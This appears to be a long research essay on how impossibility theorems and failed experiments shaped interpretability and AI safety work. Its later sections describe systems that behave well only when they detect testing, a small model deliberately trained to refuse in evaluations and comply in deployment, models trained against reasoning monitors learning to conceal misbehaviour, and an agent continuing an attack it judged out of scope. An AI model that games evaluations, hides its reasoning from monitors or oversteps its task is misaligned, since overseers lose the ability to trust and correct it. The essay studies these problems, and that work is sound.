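In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive-or, which a single-layer perceptron cannot compute. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for each input being 1 alone and combining the results.

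Researchers usually look for the method a network uses in one of two ways. They can find a part of the network, called a circuit, that does the task on its own, and then work out what each unit in it computes. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that respond to changes in their values as the algorithm's steps would. Méloux and colleagues tried both on the same network. They found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the steps to units, including perfect matches for both algorithms.

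As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but multiple interpretations remained.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection. The finding that two different algorithms can both pass the causal test perfectly is harder to dismiss, because one such case refutes the claim that the test always picks out a single explanation. The result is as conclusive as a proof on that point, but it applies to current tests and does not rule out a better one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal requirements, and report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also discuss giving up uniqueness and asking only that an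 explanation help people predict or control the network.

In November 2026, Yavuz asked a similar question about pretrained language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". (A neuron here is one unit in the layers that process each word separately.) Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons would work instead.

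Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions and replaced their values with those recorded when the model was given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This switched the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer.

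Separate subsets of this kind were more common when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The study covers only groups of 12 neurons and doesn't trace how they are connected. Two subsets may also both work because the network has two routes to the same answer, and a full explanation would then mention both. That would be less troubling than Méloux and colleagues' incompatible algorithms.

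Another of Yavuz's tests is more worrying for people who rely on such demonstrations. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons affected the answer but held no detectable information about the specific city, and the usual comparison with random neurons could not reveal this.

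### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, DeepMind researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) describes their attempt to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak, wording designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

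The competing method was a linear probe, which is in effect a single-layer perceptron that takes a language model's activations as input. The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test requests contained alarming text but were harmless, such as a request to put the text in capitals.

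The researchers expected the linear probe to do well on familiar data and the autoencoder to do better on new jailbreaks. They reasoned that a detector using only a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. They measured the chance that a detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. For the linear probe, this was above 0.999 even on the new data. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Detectors with five or more features came close to the probe but still did less well on the new jailbreaks.

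The researchers were reasonably generous to the autoencoders. When the first results were disappointing, they trained the autoencoders further on conversations, which helped but not enough. The autoencoders had one success, when a feature that responded to question marks helped the researchers discover that an early version of the data contained questions only among the harmless requests. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which improved the probe's results too, because the probe could not learn to look for question marks.

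Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same idea more broadly, in conditions where a good inductive bias ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Autoencoders sometimes beat standard methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find flaws in a dataset. The two studies are not fully independent, because two of the DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both.

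Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". In a discussion under the post, one of the DeepMind researchers listed what had added up, none of it a proof: several failures at practical tasks, a growing number of known flaws in the features, and successes that mostly seemed contrived or limited to discovery. The team doubted that a true set of features exists, which is close to the worry about uniqueness, but the doubt seems to have come from examining what autoencoders produced. The team still recommended autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour.

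### Whether the tool or the task was at fault

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment did not test the quality of the features. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a detector generalise to new data, because the best way to recognise harmful requests may not depend on a handful of human concepts. If so, the result shows a limit of interpretability in a setting where there was little reason to expect it to help. Marks also thinks that a linear probe hardly counts as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it has learned.

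Which diagnosis is right affects what a team should work on. If the features are bad, a better autoencoder might beat the probe, but if the task doesn't need interpretability, no autoencoder will. Smith and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that they were now much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win. They still counted the autoencoder's worse performance against it, because people want to detect harmful intent.

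A later result supports Marks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons instead of autoencoder features to detect harmful text, and these too usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were at a disadvantage because the researchers chose them without labels. Still, a classifier with good labels seems hard to beat at this kind of task, whatever the alternative.

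Marks would prefer tasks in which labels cannot separate what people want from what they don't. For example, someone may want to stop a classifier of biographies from relying on gender without having any data that isolates gender. Marks and colleagues had done this by having a person pick out and disable the relevant autoencoder features. But simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that this made the demonstration less impressive.

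### Autoencoders tested on known features

Korznikov and colleagues avoided the argument about tasks by creating data whose true features they knew. They generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity. They tested four current designs:

| | Three of the designs | TopK |
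|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | Almost none recovered | 99.9% recovered |
| Some features much rarer than others | 7–9% recovered | 43% recovered |

In the second setting, which is more like real language, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered almost only the most common features. This happened because a feature that rarely appears does little to improve the reconstruction. Someone who checked only the 71% figure could easily think the autoencoders were working well.

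TopK, which allows exactly the chosen number of features to be active in each example, found nearly every direction in the equal-frequency data, which means the data contained enough information to find them. The other three designs had the same data, so they must have failed because of how they were designed or trained. In the light tunnel, methods with valid proofs of identifiability likewise failed in practice. Korznikov and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against most current autoencoders than against the idea behind them. The artificial data also satisfy the assumption that features add up, which real networks may violate.

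They then compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly so. On activations from a real language model, the restricted versions scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. However, one restricted version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which is enough to turn a good part of the way towards a real feature, so its high scores do not mean that random features are just as good.

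### Where the method stood in late 2026

In December 2025, DeepMind's team, which had already cut back on one tool, changed its wider research direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly addresses AI safety problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested as an important influence. So an encouraging example from another laboratory also contributed to the change.

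Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from outside, and recent incidents have created demand for investigations into why a model misbehaved. A public statement of priorities may leave out disappointments, but nothing in this one suggests that a proof prompted the change.

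People still use sparse autoencoders. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* and introduced a new variant. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) listed them among the methods behind most current interpretability tools. But many users now expect less of them. Marks and one of the DeepMind researchers agreed that an autoencoder is best thought of as something like a clustering program, which sorts activations into useful groups without revealing the model's "true" features. This is reframing, while DeepMind's decision to move most of its effort elsewhere is closer to change.

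Several alternatives to sparse autoencoders have appeared. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author, also led the comparison with standard methods. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The worry about uniqueness applies here too, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Two descriptions could allow equally good reconstructions but suggest different things to a reader. Researchers would be unlikely to turn to this method if that worry had driven them away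 from sparse autoencoders.

Researchers at Goodfire question whether sparse autoencoders are needed at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition, and that neurons can be understood without a second network to untangle them. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary check of one large model that about 90% of neurons have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, including evidence that only a small share of neurons matters for any given word.

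*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that that share comes from a single model. Across 23 models, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, but the number needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation that involves thousands of individually clear neurons may still be too long to follow. The network determines what its neurons are, so researchers at least start from the same units, but Yavuz's results suggest that they could still disagree about which group of neurons explains an answer.

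### Comparison with the earlier cases

| Case | Proof | Failed experiments | Cheap alternative | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | Limits of single-layer machines | Years of failing to train more layers | Adaptive antennas, symbolic AI | Two of three main projects left before the book appeared |
| No free lunch | All learners equal on average | None | None | Carried on |
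| Fairness criteria | Common criteria conflict | None, but real scores showed the conflict | None that meets every criterion | Many chose one criterion, some sought near-equality |
| Private statistics | Useful data always reveal something | The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables | Adding noise, at some cost in accuracy | Adopted a new definition of privacy |
| Hidden factors, 1999 | Independence is not enough | None | None at first | Specialists added information, but others later built β-VAEs |
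| Hidden factors, 2019 | Much the same | More than 12,000 trained models | Pairs of images, where available | Turned further towards extra information |
| Feature attribution | Scores can fail to reveal a model's response | Tests on trained networks | Querying the model about one feature | Some narrowed their questions, most users carried on |
| Sparse autoencoders | Counterexamples in small networks | Tests against linear probes | Linear probes, where labels exist | DeepMind cut back, others continued |

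The clearest cases of researchers leaving a method are the perceptron and DeepMind's sparse autoencoders. In both cases, the method had failed repeatedly and the researchers had something else to work on. A proof didn't come first in either case. Stanford's engineers were already unable to train several layers years before Minsky and Papert's book, and DeepMind's researchers attributed their decision to what sparse autoencoders had failed to do.

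The two theorems about hidden factors come closest to a controlled comparison, since they make almost the same point twenty years apart. Researchers built β-VAEs despite the first theorem, while the second, which was published with a large experiment, drew a much larger response from people working on the same kind of model. But the later paper also named their methods and addressed their aims directly, so the experiment may not fully explain the larger response. The 1999 proof also influenced researchers in its own field without any experiment, because it contradicted their stated goal of recovering the original signals, which was more precise than any goal VAE researchers had.

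Feature attribution remains popular despite an impossibility proof, unfavourable tests and an easy alternative, so it doesn't fit a simple rule that experiments persuade researchers where proofs do not. One reason is that querying a model answers a question about one feature, while people often use SHAP to get an overview of all of them. Sparse autoencoders have lasted for a similar reason. Linear probes replace them only when someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, and much of the remaining enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders is about finding things nobody had thought to label.

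Proofs seem to have had more influence on what researchers tried next. Dwork's theorem drew attention to the difference that one person's record makes, and the theorems about hidden factors showed that a learner needs some further assumption or information. The work on non-unique explanations has so far led to more careful tests, such as Yavuz's, but not to a new goal that most interpretability researchers accept.

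### What the record leaves out

Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of a proof from that of an experiment, especially when money, fashion and the same few researchers appear in several explanations. The sample is also biased, because people remember an impossibility theorem if it started an argument or if someone later got around it. A theorem that persuaded a few specialists to drop an idea before others heard of it would leave little trace. A fairer study might start from a list such as Lynch's survey of more than a hundred proofs about distributed computing and follow what happened after each.

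Failed experiments are even harder to count, because they often aren't publishable, whereas a proof that something cannot work is. Smith and colleagues released their findings as informal notes because they thought the findings didn't suit a paper, and a forum moderator who promoted the post praised it partly for reporting negative results at all. Much of what historians know about the failure to train multilayer networks in the 1960s comes from interviews conducted more than twenty years later.

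The failed experiments missing from this comparison could distort it in either direction. Experiments look less influential than they are when it leaves out researchers who quietly gave up a method after a month of bad results, and more influential when it leaves out those who blamed their settings and carried on.

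## Whether theorems about AI safety resemble the earlier ones

In 2025 and 2026 researchers published several impossibility theorems about AI safety. Some concern whether anyone can tell that an arbitrary program is safe. Others concern whether tests can show that a system is aligned, meaning it behaves as people intend, or whether a system can give well-meaning users the best possible advice without also giving it to malicious ones.

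Responses to the earlier theorems help predict responses to theorems about AI safety only if the same kinds of reply still work. Researchers set aside the no-free-lunch theorems because real problems differ from the average over all possible problems. In fairness research, they accepted nearly equal error rates across groups. In work on disentanglement, they used pairs of images to make hidden factors identifiable. In privacy research, they replaced Dalenius's privacy goal for published statistics with differential privacy.

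### Clearing every safe program

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper can study the code for any length of time but may clear a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem also assumes that the programming language can express any computation and that programs have no limit on time or memory.

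If a program ever opens the safe, running it for long enough will reveal this. But some programs that never open the safe have no checkable evidence of their safety. This follows from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M and opens the safe if M stops. The second program is safe exactly when M never stops. If every safe program had checkable evidence of its safety, one could run M while searching for evidence that the second program is safe. Either M would stop or the search would succeed, so one would always learn whether M stops, which Turing proved impossible.

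Such programs can be short and easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

The impossibility result assumes unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't have. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in isolation. But no check that is much faster can be right about every program, because someone could write a program that runs the check on itself and then does the opposite of what the check predicts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves a related result in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no algorithm can certify the safety of a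 highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time, even when hardware is finite. Limits on time and memory therefore make the task possible in principle, but it can still take too long to be practical.

It helps more to restrict which programs the gatekeeper has to judge. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, which developers don't have to build. Developers could instead start from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network, for example, does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. In principle someone could check every input, but there are more than 10^240 possible 100-character messages.

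Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so the combined system always satisfies the judge. They acknowledge that someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want, and they leave that to others. They also acknowledge that an agent that runs a model in a loop may never stop, so it needs a built-in limit on its number of steps. They stress that a system that always stops can be checked but is not necessarily aligned. They suggest that a check of about 2^80 steps would be manageable, though a machine doing a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to finish it.

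Pérez-Acle restates the goal instead. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. It doesn't need a verdict on every program, and it can turn away safe programs that it isn't required to allow. The Linux kernel's extension verifier already works this way, admitting only extensions it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle also advises rule-writers to require visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a gatekeeper can confirm that a program did this but not that it will never do something else.

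### Telling aligned systems from well-behaved ones

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that passing a finite set of tests cannot show that a system is aligned. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The testers see the system's behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The system can respond to clues about whether someone is testing it.
- Among the systems that the testers consider possible, there are two that behave identically in the tests and differently elsewhere.

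The proof is short. In every tested situation, the two systems choose each action with the same probability, so they produce every possible record of the tests with the same probability. Therefore, no analysis of the records can tell the two systems apart.

The proof depends almost entirely on the last assumption and would hold even if neither system could detect a test. In that sense the theorem resembles the small no-free-lunch example, in which the labels of A and B did not determine the label of C. Clues matter because a system that uses them to recognise tests can behave well in a million tests as easily as in ten, so more tests of the same kind may not help.

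Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always marked the bridge, but in deployment they were present only half the time. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky short cut when it saw few guardrails. Each ran 100,000 times under both conditions:

| | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
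|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Santos-Grueiro built a system of the second kind to answer the possible objection that such systems are unlikely to arise, because training has an inductive bias towards simple, consistent behaviour. About 1,500 examples were enough to train a small language model to reply "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described deployment, and it did this perfectly on new requests. The experiment shows that such behaviour is easy to teach on purpose, but not that it would arise by accident. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, about two thirds of the model's replies contained neither label, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd.

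Testers can weaken the assumption about clues by making tests resemble real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this helps:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × leak)

The difference in behaviour is the largest gap, between tests and deployment, in the probability of any set of actions. The leak measures how much the system can learn from its observations about whether it is in a test. It is 0 if the system can learn nothing and about 0.69 if it can always tell. If the leak is 0.0002, the difference is at most 2 percentage points. That limit would be reassuring about rudeness but less so about sabotage, since a system that never sabotaged anything in tests could still do so in up to 2% of real cases.

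As with disentanglement, the theorem also suggests what information is missing. Santos-Grueiro recommends recording a model's internal activations during tests, because two systems may compute the same outputs differently. Testers would then need a reliable way to interpret the activations, and the troubles with sparse autoencoders suggest that one will be hard to find. Testers can also limit their claim to one that Santos-Grueiro accepts, that a good result is evidence about behaviour in conditions like those of the test.

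### Advice that helps only the right person

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said they feared a coworker would do this to them, it listed tactics to watch for. Someone planning to use those tactics could read the list just as easily. They wanted to know whether cleverer advice could avoid this problem.

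In their model, a defender and an attacker have exactly opposite interests, and an AI that can calculate more than either of them gives advice. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- Maximal helpfulness: the advice always lets the defender work out the best defence.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one situation, the advice does not let the attacker work out the best attack.
- No situational awareness: the AI cannot tell who is asking, so both sides can get the same advice.

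The proof assumes that the attacker can do any calculation that the defender can. If the defender can work out the best defence from the advice, so can the attacker. In almost all games of this kind, the attacker can then find the best attack by solving a set of simultaneous equations.

One of their examples involves guarding two targets, such as the left and right gates of a town. The defender divides guards of different strengths between the gates, and the attacker attacks one gate with half the guards' total strength. A coin toss decides a tie at the left gate, and the defender wins a tie at the right gate. The attacker should choose the left gate two thirds of the time if the guards can be divided into two groups of exactly equal strength, and half the time if they can't. With hundreds of guards, it may be practically impossible to find out whether an equal division exists. But the best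 defence uses an equal division whenever there is one, so an attacker who reads the defender's plan knows which case applies.

This example also shows that "harmful" has a narrow meaning in the theorem. If an even division is possible, a defender who follows the published plan holds off two thirds of attacks on either gate, whatever the attacker has read. The attacker's knowledge hurts only defenders who don't follow the plan. For example, a defender who always divides the guards evenly would hold off 75% of attacks if the attacker chose a gate by tossing a coin, but only 67% if the attacker had read the plan.

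In another example, the AI knows which of two places holds a treasure, but the two players don't. Each player searches one place. If both find the treasure or both miss it, they get half each. Otherwise, the one who finds it gets it all. Without advice, each player gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender gets three quarters on average. If it tells both, they both go to the right place and get half each, so public advice doesn't help the defender.

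Partial advice sometimes avoids the problem. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and knowing which one holds guarantees success to the defender in two of them and to the attacker in the other two. If the AI names the situation when it is one of the first two and gives the same vague message for the others, the defender succeeds in 75% of cases instead of 50%. But selective silence can also hurt the defender. In another example, the AI has reason to announce when a defender is strong, because this deters attack. Attackers then take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, and the defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it.

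Mattsson and colleagues present the theorem as a guide to what developers can give up. Developers could accept less than maximal helpfulness. For example, when the researchers asked Claude for an answer that would help only sincere people, it suggested keeping notes and talking to a manager. The theorem doesn't determine how much helpfulness would be lost, and competition discourages companies from holding back useful advice. Developers could also give the AI some information about who is asking, by having it ask follow-up questions or by vetting users. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict some of their most advanced models to approved users at first. An attacker may get through by imitating a defender, so these measures work only if the imitation is difficult or the developer can check the user's story.

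### When someone looks for the worst case

People could set aside the no-free-lunch theorems because nobody was choosing problems to defeat their learners. Some people do try to defeat AI safeguards, which makes worst-case claims more relevant. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, about 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe within a few steps. Running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one that the study could classify. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers, only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole time limit judged them correctly, and seven faster ones failed at every time limit.

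Training can find weaknesses in a monitor without a deliberate search. It rewards whatever scores well, so if the score depends on a monitor, training may find behaviour that the monitor misses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments in which training models against a monitor of their written reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour. It also quotes an OpenAI agent that took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agent found a route that its developers had not intended, but this doesn't show that such a system would find every weakness.

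The reply that nearly meeting a requirement is enough can also fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which tries to improve average performance, with safety research, which has to limit the worst outcomes. A safeguard that fails once in a million attempts would satisfy most standards of accuracy, but someone who can make a million independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting past it. How much this matters depends on whether one success produces an insulting poem or a working plan for a biological weapon. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that the impossibility remains even if one allows a small error rate.

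Errors can also add up over time. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers an AI system that repeatedly changes its own parameters, with a gate that approves or rejects each change. Suppose the system will make a million changes, and the gate's chance of approving a harmful one must be at most one in a million. If the gate relies on a score that averages one standard deviation higher for safe changes than for harmful ones, the cutoff has to be so strict that the gate would approve only about 87 of every million safe changes. A gate that required a proof of safety, and could find one for half of the safe changes, would approve 500,000 of every million.

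The figure of 87 depends heavily on how good the score is. With a separation of five standard deviations, the same formula gives nearly 600,000. But Scrivens measured separations below 0.1 in three test systems, so 87 may be the more relevant figure. The result doesn't rule out systems that nearly satisfy the condition, but an error rate that is low enough for one decision may be far too high for a million, so people need to set their tolerance for the whole series.

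### Choosing which systems to build

An adversary can choose the hardest program, but the developer decides which programs the gatekeeper accepts. If it accepts only programs that come with a proof of safety, a program written to deceive it won't run, because it has no valid proof. Pérez-Acle's theorem implies that such a gatekeeper must also reject some safe programs, which reduces usefulness but not safety. This is the best reason to think that the undecidability theorems matter less than they seem to. Even *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which is pessimistic, reports that many researchers expect hard constraints to make the problem somewhat easier.

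The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal takes this approach. Developers would combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a program that verifies that the AI meets the specification within that model. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open and changing world is a lot to assume. This objection is serious for an assistant that talks to millions of people, but weaker for a program that controls a pump or checks a proof, because its developers can describe most of what matters in advance.

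The approach is also hard to apply to today's leading systems, which developers train instead of assembling from proven parts. Scrivens tested a proof-based gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate approved about 35% of safe changes, but its guarantee depended on estimates of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to changes in its parameters. Scrivens could prove limits on this sensitivity only for versions with far fewer adjustable parameters.

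Researchers got around Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons by moving to more flexible machines and giving up Rosenblatt's guarantee that training would succeed. To get around the theorems about AI safety, developers would make the opposite trade, accepting less flexible machines to regain a guarantee. They have a strong commercial reason not to, unless customers or governments insist on the guarantee.

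Careful design helps less with the other theorems. A developer who could build only aligned systems would not need tests to distinguish them from misaligned ones, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a general-purpose model is aligned. Developers can control who asks a model for advice only by restricting access.

### The pessimists' case

The first of Großmann's three claims is that alignment is not well defined, because people disagree about values and AI may change the values they later judge it by. Judging AI by its results doesn't help. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, its developers would have considered it aligned. But if transformers eventually caused great harm, someone judging by results would have to call it misaligned.

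The second claim is that alignment cannot be solved even for a fixed target. Großmann cites the theorems about undecidability and public advice, along with evidence that monitors miss things and that training optimises imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Großmann also argues that approximate alignment is not good enough, because even rare failures become numerous when millions of people use a system, and some could spread if systems copied themselves.

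The third claim is that alignment would not be enough, because well-behaved systems can cause harm together. Großmann describes an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that nobody had shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

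The best reply to the second claim is that developers can have a solution without having a guarantee. Großmann concedes that developers can solve narrow alignment problems and that alignment is still an important way to control risk. The argument about rare failures also gives developers a reason to work harder on alignment, because lowering the failure rate prevents more failures when people use a system more. Over ten billion requests, a failure rate of one in a million means 10,000 failures, while a rate of one in a billion means ten.

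This reply doesn't cover failures so severe that even one is unacceptable. For those, a developer needs further protection, such as limits on what the system can do or a person who reviews its most dangerous actions. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will miss only one attack in a million. But an attacker will look for attacks that both miss, so relying on their independence would be unwise.

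Großmann's claim about collective effects doesn't depend on an impossibility theorem, and it is the most convincing of the three. It supports Großmann's advice to invest now in institutions that can cope with harm from AI. But it doesn't show that aligning individual systems is pointless, since a group of misaligned agents would probably be harder to manage.

Some papers draw much stronger conclusions. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) lists research programmes that its theorems supposedly rule out, including constitutional AI (training a model on written principles), interpretability research and automated safety verification. Part of its argument is that following a complex constitution requires a system flexible enough to approximate any function. But a network that could represent a catastrophic function has not necessarily learned one. People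 similarly read Minsky and Papert's book as if its results applied to every kind of neural network.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. But the unprovable truths in the proof have the form "no short program prints this prompt", which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would let no harmful ones through. Plenty of evidence shows that people can get past existing guardrails, but this theorem doesn't show that they will always be able to.

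### What researchers, developers and regulators will probably do

Researchers will probably keep proving such theorems, but an established safety group is unlikely to close a major project mainly because of one before the end of 2029. When researchers turned away from perceptrons and sparse autoencoders, practical failures came first. A group that gave up a major project and named a theorem as its main reason, without first running into practical trouble, would refute this prediction. Most researchers who accept a safety theorem will restate their goal. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* already does this. It argues from Gödel and Turing that powerful AI will be unpredictable, then proposes a different way to manage it.

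The theorem about tests should have more influence on methods than the undecidability theorems, because it shows what kind of information to add. Researchers working on disentanglement also responded to an impossibility theorem by adding information. By the end of 2029, most leading developers will probably publish some evidence from inside their models when they assess the risk of deception, and will try harder to disguise their tests. Anthropic already examined Claude Opus 4.6's activations before release, so the theorem would strengthen an existing trend. The prediction will be wrong if most developers' safety reports in 2029 still rely only on their models' outputs and actions.

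Developers will probably respond to the conflict over advice by checking who is asking, at least for dangerous subjects such as hacking and biology. Vetting lets them keep giving approved users full answers, while vaguer answers would make the product worse for everyone. They also have reasons to vet users that are unrelated to the theorem. This prediction will be wrong if, in 2029, the leading companies give anonymous and approved users the same answers on these subjects, whether detailed or vague.

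Developers are much less likely to restrict their general-purpose systems to designs that they can prove safe. They will use proofs for small, well-defined parts, such as the software that controls an agent's permissions, and rely on tests, monitoring and time limits for the rest. Users of feature attribution also kept a convenient method after a theorem showed its limits, and developers would have a further reason to do so, because provably safe designs would be less capable as well as less convenient. This prediction would be wrong if a leading developer replaced its main model with one that comes with a proof covering its behaviour in ordinary use.

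Regulators will probably ask for tests, records and regular updates instead of proofs, because companies can produce these and officials can check them. New York's hiring law likewise requires figures that employers can calculate. Vassilev, who works at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows a pessimistic theorem with advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules against them. A law that required a mathematical proof of safety before a general-purpose model could be released would be the clearest evidence against this prediction.

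If regulators begin to require access to a model's internal workings, their official reasons will probably be mainly about an incident in which a system passed its tests and then caused harm, because an incident is easier to explain to legislators than a proof. A rule officially justified by the indistinguishability theorem, with no mention of such an incident, would be evidence against this prediction.
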